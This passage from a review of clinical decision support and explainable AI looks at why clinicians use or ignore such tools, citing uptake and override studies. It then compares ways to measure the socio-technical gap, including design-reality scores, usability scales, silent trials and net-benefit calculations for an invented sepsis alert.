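Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that perform well. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although its mechanism is not fully understood. Clinical testing showed that it works, and patients don't need to know how.

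The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an incomplete explanation need not be false. A score may in fact have risen mainly because of a lactate result, and knowing this is enough for a doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up the samples. Afroogh and colleagues also define a black box so that a completely faithful explanation would turn it into an interpretable model, which settles part of the dispute by definition. Their evidence about behaviour is harder to dismiss, because in one study they cite, people trusted explanations with no useful information about as much as genuine ones.

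In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) had already responded differently to the failures of explanation. They argue that an explanation is always for someone and about something, so a designer should decide who needs it, what they need to know and how to present it before choosing a method. A developer looking for a fault needs technical detail. A doctor usually knows little about models and needs something quick that helps with the decision. A patient may need to understand a decision well enough to contest it. On this view, many disappointing results come from giving doctors explanations designed for developers.

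This reply fits the evidence from Zurich and from the experiment by Hur and colleagues, but its specific recommendations have had mixed results. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for doctors and patients, and SHAP for developers and auditors, but the German cardiologists preferred SHAP. The recommendation may be wrong, or doctors may prefer one kind of explanation but make better decisions with another. That study did not measure which kind led to better decisions. The Zurich researchers also gave a reason to distrust counterfactuals for treatment decisions, since a change that lowers the score may not help the patient.

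Supporters of redesign therefore need to show that doctors with a well-designed explanation catch more of the model's mistakes than doctors who see only its output. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research suggesting that the benefit depends largely on whether an explanation lets people check whether an output is correct. Most of the studies here asked whether clinicians liked, understood or trusted the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them tell when the model was wrong.

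A trial for certification can show that a sepsis model works well on average, but the night nurse still won't know from it whether this patient's score relies on a pulse from two hours ago. The nurse could check this in seconds from a list of the inputs and the time of each reading, without Shapley values.

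## How much of the failure to adopt does the gap explain?

Clinicians usually don't use decision support when they are free to ignore it. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada et al., 2022) combined 55 controlled studies published between 2000 and 2020. Across 60 study arms, 3,607 clinicians had access to a system, and their average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Mismatches between a system and its setting can explain some of the low uptake, but so can a lack of money or cases simple enough that clinicians don't need advice.

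### What counts as uptake

Kouri and colleagues measured uptake as the number of times clinicians used or opened a system divided by the number of times they could have. The studies counted in different units, and the unit makes a large difference. Clinicians responded to 26.1% of alerts and similar events and used the system for 32.9% of patients or visits, but 65.6% of clinicians used it at least once. For example, if ten doctors each see 20 patients for whom a tool could help, and seven of the doctors use it only once, uptake is 70% by doctor but 3.5% by patient.

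The true average uptake may be lower than 34.2%. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that researchers are more likely to report it when it is high. In 48 of the 55, the people who developed the system also wrote the study. Uptake also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to uptake of the next system a hospital buys. Only eight of the studies took place on hospital wards, where a sepsis alert would have to work.

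The 34.2% figure measures use, and a doctor can open a system without following its advice. Only some of the remaining 65.8% is failure, because leaving the system closed may be sensible, such as when a doctor already knows the right dose.

### Overrides

For alerts, hospitals often count overrides instead, and override rates are highest for drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction alerts, with a range of 49% to 96% across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, still puts the upper end for medication alerts above 90%.

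Recent override rates for individual alerts are lower. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covered 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down.

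Many of these overrides look reasonable. In 661 of the 742 blood-pressure overrides, clinicians selected a reason saying they would take some other step, most often repeating the measurement. Repeating it is ordinary care before a change of drug, though selecting the reason doesn't prove that anyone did it. Clinicians overrode 60% of painkiller alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only 4% of the rest, probably because they assumed that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. The override rate for this alert also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, so a single hospital-wide rate would not represent either department.

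*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care. An override may also mean that the message was a duplicate or came at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a badly timed alert that prompts hospital doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. Overrides of that alert are evidence of a socio-technical gap, but an override may not be if the doctor has good reason to think the patient is an exception.

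### The reasons people report

*Exploring the role of professional identity* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 131 studies of what helps or hinders CDSS implementation. It counted 1,219 factors, although the categories in its summary table add up to 1,243. The most common factor, in 67 studies, was whether the system fits existing workflows and organisational structures. Whether its functions meet users' needs and threats to professional control, autonomy or role each came up in 58 studies. Time pressure was next, with 52.

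Professional identity is people's sense of themselves as members of a profession, including the expertise and authority that go with it. The same system can threaten one doctor's identity and strengthen another's. In one of the reviewed studies, senior physicians insisted that they should not surrender their autonomy to the software, while junior physicians felt more autonomous because they depended less on their seniors. In another, the system gave nurses the same access to scientific evidence as doctors, which led to disputes about who controlled medical decisions. Far more studies reported a threat to control (58) than an enhancement of it (15).

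Whether such resistance belongs to the gap depends on what counts as a requirement. Software can meet or fail to meet a doctor's wish to be able to reject advice, but a hospital might reasonably refuse a surgeon's wish that nurses see less of the evidence. If every reason for not using a system counts as an unmet requirement, the gap explains all non-adoption by definition, and the explanation is empty. To test whether the gap explains non-adoption, a hospital would have to write down the requirements before launch and then check whether staff use the system less where it leaves more of them unmet.

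*Identifying barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of computerized clinical decision support* (Abell, Naicker and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar ranking from 44 hospital studies, which yielded 227 barriers and 130 facilitators. Fit with workflow was again the most common theme, appearing in 19 studies, followed by the usefulness of the output in practice, in 17. The two reviews probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

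### Why these counts do not weigh causes

Counting the studies that mention a factor doesn't measure how much that factor reduces use. In an invented example, 100 hospitals each abandon a system. Staff complained about workflow at 60 of them, and the money ran out at ten others. If a better workflow would have saved ten of the 60 systems, and more money would have saved all ten of the others, each problem caused ten abandonments, although workflow complaints were six times as common.

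The counts also depend on whom researchers ask. Abell and colleagues found that 40 of their 44 studies clearly included clinical staff, who deal with workflow problems every day but rarely see the budget. Only one study specifically reported higher costs under uncertain funding as a barrier, and only two covered barriers to adoption by patients. Interviewing more finance directors would probably have changed the ranking.

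Most of the reviewed studies also lack a comparison with hospitals where staff use the system. If staff there complain about workflow just as often, those complaints can't explain why staff elsewhere don't use it. The number of studies in a category depends partly on how broad the category is. "Fit with workflow" covers both a slow login and a badly timed alert, while a narrower category will include fewer studies even if its effect is larger.

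Kouri and colleagues came closer to weighing causes, because they compared uptake between systems with and without each of 52 features. Two features predicted higher uptake: a formal check that the patient data the system needed were available and good enough, and an effort to deal with obstacles outside the software, such as the cost of a drug. If the first association were causal, the check would raise uptake in an average system from 34% to about 64%, with a confidence interval of 40% to 82%.

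Both features concern how well the advice fits the setting, which supports the gap as an explanation. No feature of the software or its content was a significant predictor, but this evidence is limited because 52 of the 55 studies gave advice at the moment of need, leaving few without it for comparison. The researchers also had to rely on what papers and their authors reported, and only seven study arms had dealt with outside obstacles.

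The features in the final model accounted for 38.6% of the variation in uptake between studies. This figure does not measure how much of the failure to adopt the gap explains, because one of the variables was the unit in which a study had counted uptake. Choosing predictors from 52 candidates with only 58 study arms also tends to inflate such a figure. Kouri and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

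### NASSS and the rural pilot

Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Adoption* that lists of barriers are a useful start but can't explain why a project fails, because the factors affect one another. They propose the NASSS framework instead, named after non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. They based it on earlier frameworks and six British case studies of health and care technology, with more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews.

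For each of the seven NASSS domains, the user judges whether the project is simple (few parts, predictable), complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (changeable, unpredictable and hard to break down into parts). In the case studies, complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, while programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. But Greenhalgh and colleagues developed the framework while following these programmes, so their judgements of complexity may partly reflect how well each programme was going.

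One of their cases is good evidence that fit matters, although it involved video consultations rather than a CDSS. A hospital offered appointments over Skype in three specialties. Clinicians in young adult diabetes and cancer surgery came to hold about 20% of follow-up appointments that way, but the prenatal diabetes clinic abandoned the service. Its patients usually saw several clinicians and carried their own paper notes, which a doctor could not read over video. All three specialties used the same software, so the software alone can't explain the difference.

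*Opportunities and Challenges Associated with the Pilot Implementation of Clinical Decision Support* applies NASSS to a CDSS that a rural hospital in New South Wales piloted but did not continue using. Emergency doctors had a mobile app that displayed patient information and test results. Nurses had a dashboard with alerts for monitoring COVID-19 patients, some of them at home. The researchers interviewed six clinicians, three managers and three of the vendor's staff after the pilot ended.

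| NASSS domain | What it covers | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The illness and the patients | Most of the COVID-19 patients did not need round-the-clock monitoring |
| Technology | The software, its data and the skills it takes | Servers crashed, oxygen readings were wrong, and the app could not write to the patient record |
| Value proposition | Who benefits, and how much | Nobody formally evaluated the benefits |
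| Adopters | Staff, patients and carers | About half of the first 10 to 15 emergency users soon stopped |
| Organisation | Leadership, resources and routines | The employee who drove the project resigned |
| Wider context | Policy, funding and society | The state agency behind the scheme did not continue its support |
| Adaptation over time | How all of these change together | The vendor fixed many early faults, but users who had left did not return |

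The gap accounts for part of this failure. Doctors who checked a test result in the app had to look at it again in the record, because the record could not register that they had already seen it. The app could technically have been connected to write back to the record, but the project plan did not include this and the hospital had no IT specialist with the right skills. The mismatch therefore persisted for lack of money and staff. It also made money harder to find, since doctors used the app less and managers had little benefit to show. When the managers had to decide, one said, "we could not make a compelling argument to continue on".

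If a pilot needs both a working connection and a budget, the lack of either can end it, so no one can sensibly assign each a percentage of the blame. The same problem arises whenever we ask how much of non-adoption the gap explains. A hospital can still ask which fix would have made a difference. Here, a working connection alone might not have been enough after the project lost the person who drove it.

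Use of the tools may also have depended on how involved staff were in designing them. The emergency doctors helped design their app and used it for three to six months, while the nurses had little say in their dashboard and stopped using it after two weeks. But the tools were different, and the nurses received theirs during a pandemic. The researchers had also built their interview questions around the seven NASSS domains, which may have prompted interviewees to find something to say about each.

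### How the reasons change

Abell and colleagues assigned none of their 357 barriers and facilitators to the NASSS domain of adaptation over time, mainly because few researchers had studied it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, tried to address this lack of research by sorting 67 hospital studies according to how long the system had been in use.

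Problems with the system itself and with its fit into the workplace came up in every period, from the first months to more than five years after launch. By contrast, clinicians discussed the system's results, such as better or slower care, mostly in the first year. They seldom doubted the accuracy of the data going into it until the second half of that year, perhaps because such faults take experience to notice. Reports of workarounds mainly concerned systems more than five years old.

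The fit between a CDSS and its clinical setting can also get worse over time. In two of the studies, changes to other hospital software disrupted how clinicians used a CDSS, in one case more than five years after the CDSS was launched. A hospital that checks the fit only at launch would miss such disruptions.

Complaints about fit persist as staff gain experience, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. However, Newton and colleagues compared different systems at different ages rather than following the same systems over time. Nearly half of their 70 measurements came from the first six months after launch, and they had to exclude 196 otherwise suitable papers that did not report the time since launch. The later studies also cover only systems that hospitals kept. They miss any that hospitals dropped early because of poor fit, so they may understate how much fit matters.

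### Good advice that clinicians stopped using

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a specialist referral hospital. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The four-week trial tracked 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30%, even though expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers detected no harm to patients.

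Doctors also opened the tool less often as their shifts went on, with the odds falling by 28% for each additional hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of all patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil attributes the fall in use over the four weeks to fatigue during shifts, but doctors get tired in the first week as well as the fourth, so fatigue alone can't explain the fall unless the shifts also got longer. The novelty may have worn off. Doctors may also have concluded that the tool did little for them, since patients spent 4.9 hours in the department with or without it. They did not reject it altogether, because the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. An accurate answer that saves no time may fail to meet a busy doctor's needs, which would be a gap. Alternatively, the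 doctors may have already known the answer, in which case the low use did no harm.

An antibiotic prescribing tool in Western Australia shows that a tool can be widely installed but little used. After a one-year pilot in Geraldton in 2022, the WA Country Health Service introduced the tool, Antimicrobial Pathways, in 46 hospitals, according to Digital Health CRC's interview with its vendor, *In conversation with John Shanks, Kraken Coding*. The health service's *Antimicrobial Stewardship Policy* lists it among the sources that must guide prescribing. But *Digital Prescribing Tool Faces Hospital Adoption Hurdles* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation in which nearly three-quarters of the sites had little or no sustained use.

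Prescribing improved where clinicians used the tool, though more careful prescribers may also have been more willing to use it. Most use was at smaller, remote sites, while larger ones struggled to integrate the tool. It helped when local pharmacists promoted the tool and when it connected smoothly to the EHR. As with the video consultations, the product was much the same everywhere, so most of the difference must lie in the sites and in how they introduced it. The gap is a good explanation when a product succeeds in one place and fails in another, but a weaker one when a pilot ends because its budget runs out. No study here has measured how common each kind of failure is.

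### High adoption without a tested fit

If a poor fit always kept clinicians away, heavy use would be a sign of a good fit. Figures on AI seem to show heavy use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of physicians had adopted at least one of 17 listed uses of AI, and another 9% were uncertain which of them their practice offered. The report describes the combined 81% as "any awareness or use", but the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, states that 81% of American physicians use AI in their practices.

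Most of the common uses are not decision support:

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
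| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Assistive diagnosis, at 17%, is the clearest case of decision support on the list. Research summaries are borderline, because they become decision support only when the physician asks about a patient and supplies the details. The 17% also leaves out older systems such as drug-interaction alerts, unless physicians think of them as AI. Like the 65.6% in the meta-analysis, all these figures count people rather than occasions of use, so a physician who tried a diagnostic tool once may have ticked the same box as one who relies on it every day.

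Physicians reportedly often use AI ahead of hospital policy, but the American Medical Association's survey gives no figure for this. *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026) is one source of this claim, and it cites an unnamed survey in which only 28% of physicians reported clear institutional policies on AI and three in four had caught errors in its output. If these figures are right, many physicians are using tools that they know make mistakes, in hospitals that may not have decided what the tools are for. They may have good reasons, such as saving time, but their use doesn't show that the tools meet the hospital's other requirements.

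Uptake reflects the choices of whoever decides whether to use the tool, while the gap also includes the needs of people who have no say in those choices. Suppose a doctor uses an assistant for every discharge letter and saves ten minutes each time, but one letter in 50 gives the wrong dose. Uptake is 100% and the doctor is satisfied, but some patients aren't getting the right dose, and the hospital will find out only if somebody checks the letters against the record.

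## How can the gap be measured?

There is no accepted measure of the socio-technical gap. Uptake is easy to measure but leaves out the needs of people who have no say in whether to use a system. Other possible measures range from months of fieldwork to a one-line formula. Some produce a number and others a list of problems. Each would detect only some of the faults in the invented sepsis alert.

### Realistic tests and cheap substitutes

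In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanation methods into three levels, which Liao and Xiao describe from most to least costly. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do their real task with the real system. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as rating the quality of an explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a computed proxy for what they would want, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions.

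The same levels apply to a whole CDSS. Researchers could observe doctors using the sepsis alert on the wards for several months. They could instead give doctors ten written cases with the alert's output and ask what they would do. Or a programmer could run the model on last year's records and compute the AUC in an afternoon.

Realistic tests take time, money and trained researchers. They also inconvenience participants, may raise ethical problems and are hard to repeat. Sokol and Vogt (2024) point out in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that researchers can compute an extra metric afterwards with little effort, but can't easily rerun a user study with a different design.

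Liao and Xiao accept measures that need few resources as proxies, provided that researchers validate them against more realistic ones. Sokol and Vogt's findings support this condition. They found that tests with real experts working on real problems can give very different results from simplified tests, and that people's reports can contradict their performance. They also found that results tend not to hold outside the test setting, which limits realistic studies too. For example, a successful trial in a day clinic is weak evidence about a night ward.

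The choice of test cases also affects realism. If five of the ten written cases involve sepsis, doctors may learn to trust the alert, whereas on the invented wards three out of four alerts are false.

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a study from November 2026, illustrates how hard validation can be. To test a formula that scored explanations automatically, the researchers asked three physicians to rate 50 explained predictions about intensive-care patients. They selected ten cases for each of five levels of computed score, from excellent to boilerplate. But the scores of the selected cases didn't match the intended levels, and the program that wrote the explanations was faulty. It listed sodium as raising the risk in almost every case, whatever the patient's sodium level. The physicians' ratings are therefore a poor guide to how the formula would perform on sound explanations.

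*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) used a program, the "synthetic psychologist", in place of clinicians. The study expanded data from 276 clinical interviews into 480,000 simulations in which the program accepted an AI's rating of depression and trauma symptoms, raised or lowered it, or deferred the decision. A confirmation step increased acceptance by 23%.

However, the synthetic psychologist accepts advice with probabilities that the researchers chose, and their rules turn some overrides into acceptances when overriding the AI is made harder. More friction can therefore only increase acceptance in the simulation, while a real psychologist might get annoyed and stop using the tool. The simulated behavior is not evidence of how clinicians behave until someone compares it with theirs. The program also clicks through the real interface, which makes it useful for finding faults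 such as broken buttons before anyone recruits clinicians.

### A map instead of a score

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) compares the gap to a canyon between two mountains. Even if nobody can fill the canyon, anyone who wants to bridge it needs to know where it is narrow. The paper does not try to put a number on the gap.

Ehsan and colleagues' framework has a technical side, for what the system can do, and a social side, for what people in the organisation need. People applying it use existing guidelines for AI and interface design to describe both sides, then look for where the gap seems easiest and hardest to narrow and decide what to change. To connect the two sides, the framework uses newer ideas about what an explanation can include. For example, Ehsan's earlier work proposed showing users who had done what with the system's advice,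 when, and why. The Zurich doctor who wanted to know whether the team had ordered a scan after a high score was asking for something similar.

The framework came out of two projects, one in sales and one in mental health. In the sales project, a large technology company had spent $5 million on an AI system that recommended prices for deals worth $500,000 to $2 million. The system was 90% accurate and displayed its confidence level and the three most important factors. But only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those, or about one seller in 500, found it useful. The usual technical measures had not indicated that so few sellers would use the system or find it useful.

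Ehsan and colleagues then applied the framework to a third project, in cybersecurity. They report that it helped them find the most promising and most difficult parts of the gap, and that the resulting changes made the system easier to understand and act on. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own framework. They had also been closely involved in the earlier projects, and the sales company had recruited one of them to work on its problem. A hospital without such people might benefit less from the framework.

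For the sepsis alert, a map could show the nurses' whiteboard on the social side and a blank space opposite it, because the software has no equivalent. This would help the developers more than a score would. But two teams could draw different maps of the same ward, and a hospital could not use the maps to tell whether the gap had shrunk since last year.

### The design-reality gap

*Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) offers the closest thing to a ready-made score. It argues that the risk of failure grows with the distance between current reality and what a system's design requires or assumes. It divides this distance into seven dimensions and illustrates them with two cases. One was a successful American network that let 26 people with AIDS contact each other and consult an encyclopaedia from home. The other was an expert system for coloscopy,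 an examination of the bowel, that a British hospital tried and abandoned.

| Dimension | The patients' network | The expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Patients could look things up or ask each other | It produced statistics for which there was little demand |
| Technology | Basic computers and existing connections | It needed much more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
| Processes | It supported the ways patients already looked for information | It automated decisions that staff had made themselves |
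| Objectives and values | Patients valued contact with each other | Medical staff feared automation, and managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | One nurse, part of the time | Staff found it hard to use |
| Management and structures | It fitted the existing ones | Little gap |
| Other resources (money and time) | $350 of equipment per patient, with access at any hour | It was slow and expensive to run |

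In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks turned the idea into a step-by-step guide for assessing risk in government projects. Heeks (2006) developed it for healthcare in *Health information systems*. In the scored version of the method, users rate each dimension from 0 (no gap) to 10 (complete mismatch) and add up the ratings, for a maximum of 70. A project that scores 14 or less may well succeed. One that scores 57 or more will almost certainly fail unless someone narrows the gaps. Three bands of increasing risk lie in between.

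Adding up the ratings can hide a serious problem. Suppose the sepsis alert scores 0 on six dimensions and 10 on "other resources" because nobody is free to answer it at night. Its total of 10 falls in the safest band, even though the alert is useless for half the day. A hospital should therefore look at the individual ratings first.

The score also differs from the gap as Gambetti and colleagues defined it in 2025. It measures how much would have to change for the system to work as designed, whether or not the change is desirable. Heeks and colleagues point out that a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing, and hospitals buy systems to change something. Bigger changes may bring bigger benefits and more risk, so the aim isn't a score of zero. An unmet requirement, by contrast, has no benefit in itself.

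Heeks recommended using the method before a project to assess its risk and afterwards to explain what happened, according to *Mind the gap* (Barata, Cunha and Melo Santos, 2018), a questionnaire study of a hospital's systems. In *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, Lessa, Negash and Belachew used it midway through a land-records project in an Ethiopian city. They collected data from four groups of stakeholders, found more serious gaps in management, staffing and objectives than in parts of the technology, and drew up an action plan.

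The 2006 model has been used much more than it has been validated. It was based on published literature, case analysis and pilot testing. In a more recent application, Makumbani and Tsibolane (2024), in *Design-Reality Gap Analysis of Health Information Systems Failure*, interviewed eight staff members at a South African public hospital whose information system had collapsed in 2022. The manufacturer no longer supported the system, nobody at the hospital knew its Linux operating system, and the hospital lost patient data going back to 1999. The researchers rated the gap in words, as high for skills and low for objectives, and gave no total score.

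These ratings are consistent with what happened, but the researchers made them after the collapse, so they can't show that a rating in 2021 would have predicted it. The ratings also depend on who was interviewed. The interviewees included five clerks, two IT employees and a nurse who managed the operating theatre, but no doctors, although doctors reportedly found the system time-consuming. The two IT employees gave different accounts of who was responsible for checking the system for security weaknesses. When accounts differ, a team rating the gap has to decide which to use.

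Verbeke, Karara and Nyssen (2015), in *Human Factors Predicting Failure and Success in Hospital Information System Implementations*, came closer to a statistical test. They scored 14 possible causes of failure at 19 hospitals in six African countries where they had helped install the same record system. The average score correlated strongly with how well the project had gone (*r* = 0.95). However, managers and an outside evaluator judged both the causes and the success, apparently already knowing the outcome. One of the causes, low user satisfaction, is also nearly the same thing as failure.

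Poor match with existing practice, the factor closest to the socio-technical gap, had a weak correlation (0.27) that was not statistically significant. Too few hospitals had this problem for a useful test, because the researchers had tried to avoid it. The 14 factors also differed substantially from Heeks's dimensions. None of these studies scored projects in advance and then checked which failed, so the bands are best treated as a rule of thumb.

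### Usability and workload scales

Questionnaires are cheaper than any of this fieldwork. The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use." Users rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and a simple formula converts their answers into a score from 0 to 100. To measure workload, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed for people such as pilots. After a task, users rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

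The international standard for usability covers effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, according to *Comparison of usability evaluation methods for a health information system*. The System Usability Scale (SUS) records only what users think, so a hospital has to count errors and time the task to learn whether doctors find the right patient with the alert and how long it takes them.

A system can also score well on the System Usability Scale (SUS) despite a large gap. Doctors might give a sepsis pop-up 85 out of 100 because it is clear and closes with one click, even though it relies on readings that are two hours old. The score leaves out nurses who never receive the alert, because only users fill in the questionnaire.

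Workload scores are hard to interpret because a useful alert may add work. If the NASA-TLX score rises after launch, the hospital still has to judge whether the extra effort was worthwhile. When staff fill in the form also matters, because a form that covers a single alert will miss the cumulative effect of interruptions over a shift.

Researchers often postpone using even these inexpensive scales. *Explainability in action*, a study from July 2026, tested explanations of healthcare models with six computed metrics, including how faithful the explanations were to the model and how simple they were. No clinician reviewed the explanations. The paper lists the SUS, the NASA-TLX and clinicians' accuracy among future measures.

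### A checklist for explanations

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed way to assess explanations, with 14 items based on a qualitative study and earlier research. Some items come with a suggested metric, while others only require researchers to report or discuss something.

The checklist begins with the purpose of the explanations. Three clinical items follow: relevance to the task, coherence with medical knowledge, and actionability, which means whether the explanation helps a clinician decide what to do. Clinicians rate each on a four-point scale, for example from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Five items concern the explanations' technical quality:

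- **Correctness:** the share of explanations that match a known right answer, where one exists.
- **Confidence:** how much the explanations vary when researchers recompute them on random samples of the data or retrain the model.
- **Consistency:** whether different explanation methods name the same inputs and agree on whether each raises or lowers the risk.
- **Robustness:** how researchers combined several explanation methods, if they did.
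- **Causal validity:** whether the explanation reflects causes or only correlations.

The remaining items cover the patient's course over time, bias, the causes of wrong predictions, the interpretation of the findings and the limits of the explanations.

Brankovic and colleagues warn that a sum of the clinical ratings gives little more than a general impression, because each rating captures something different. Items can also conflict, as when an explanation seems actionable but the input it highlights doesn't cause the illness. In their own example, a long hospital stay is a sign of higher risk, but a doctor can do nothing about it, so Brankovic and colleagues would keep length of stay off the main display or show it only as optional context. This reduces clutter, but a doctor who doesn't see it may not realise that the score depends on it.

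The coherence rating has a further weakness, because a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can also earn high marks.

Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to refine it with a wider panel of experts. In August 2026, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* still described it as awaiting validation in clinical settings. The same paper reports that no validated instrument yet covers both an explanation's faithfulness to the model and its clinical relevance. The checklist also assesses only the explanation, so the sepsis alert could pass every item and still go to the wrong person.

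### Silent trials and usage logs

In a silent trial, the software reads each result as it arrives and stores a timestamped score that clinicians don't see. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. They can also count how many alerts each ward would have received per shift, how many would have come after treatment had begun, and how often an input was missing. A silent trial of the sepsis alert would have revealed the two-hour delay in the night readings, provided that the software recorded when each reading arrived.

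Running an alert silently also makes the results easier to interpret. When an alert is live, a doctor may respond by giving antibiotics early, and the patient may then never meet the formal criteria for sepsis. In the records, this success looks like a false alert. A silent trial avoids this problem because the alert can't influence treatment, although doctors' ordinary decisions still affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis.

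The silent trials by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues revealed problems with timing and repeated alerts that a single AUC would not have shown. But because nobody reads the alerts during a silent trial, it can't show whether doctors would believe them, whether the pop-ups would interrupt doctors at a bad moment, or whether nurses would want the alerts too.

After the silent trial, when clinicians start seeing the alerts, usage logs record who saw each one, when they opened or dismissed it, and sometimes what they ordered next. Logs cost little, cover every shift, and don't depend on memory. Usage data for SHAKED, the language-model system for emergency doctors, showed that use fell over four weeks and also over the course of each shift. A single survey could easily have missed these declines.

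Alert logs show that a doctor dismissed an alert, but not why. A dismissed sepsis alert looks the same whether the doctor was too busy, disagreed with it, or had started antibiotics an hour earlier. Linking the log to the treatment record can identify the patients already on antibiotics, and a short interview may explain some of the other dismissals. Logs also don't show whether an alert prompted the order that followed it, because the doctor might have placed the order anyway. Nor do they show when an alert should have gone to a nurse who never received it.

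### Net benefit

The trade-off between missed cases and false alerts needs a common unit. Decision curve analysis, a method from 2006, provides one called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here *n* is the number of patients, *TP* is the number of true positives (patients with sepsis whom the alert flags), and *FP* is the number of false positives (patients without sepsis whom it flags). The threshold probability, *p*, is what *Decision curve analysis* defines as the lowest risk at which a decision-maker, such as a doctor or patient, would choose to act.

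This threshold implies a weight for false alerts. Suppose that treating a patient with sepsis does an amount of good *B*, and treating a patient without it does an amount of harm *H*. A doctor who is undecided at a risk of *p* must think the expected good, *p* × *B*, equals the expected harm, (1 − *p*) × *H*, so *H*/*B* = *p*/(1 − *p*). At a threshold of 0.1, one false alert does a ninth as much harm as one correct alert does good, and at 0.2 it does a quarter as much.

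The invented alert flags 48 patients with sepsis and 141 without it per 1,000 admissions. At *p* = 0.1, its net benefit is 0.048 − 0.141 × 1/9, or 0.032, the same as finding 32 patients with sepsis per 1,000 admissions with no false alerts. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* explains, for a cancer model, that a useful model has to beat two simple policies, treating nobody and treating everybody. The alert beats both, since treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 and treating all 1,000 patients for sepsis would have a net benefit of −0.044.

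Of the 48 correct alerts, 24 come after treatment has begun, yet the standard formula counts them as successes. Counting them as false alerts instead would be a rather strict assumption, since a late alert interrupts a doctor but doesn't cause unnecessary antibiotics. A milder option is to count them as neither.

| How late alerts count | Net benefit at p = 0.1 | Net benefit at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
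| As correct | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| As neither correct nor false | 0.008 | −0.011 |
| As false | 0.006 | −0.017 |

Either way of discounting late alerts removes most of the benefit at *p* = 0.1. At *p* = 0.2, the alert scores worse than no alert under both methods. Accounting for timing therefore matters more than which method is used.

Net benefit can also show which of two models to use when the AUC does not. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models for prostate cancer risk. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61), but its predicted risks were less accurate as percentages, so a clinician could not tell from these results which model to use.

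The formula doesn't supply the threshold, though. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the threshold "preference", and recommends a model only if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. Choosing the threshold *p* is the same as choosing the weight *w* in the earlier example, where one missed case counted as much as *w* false alerts, because *w* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. The night doctor who set *w* at 10 would act at a risk of about 9%, and the head of patient safety, with a *w* of 100, would act at about 1%.

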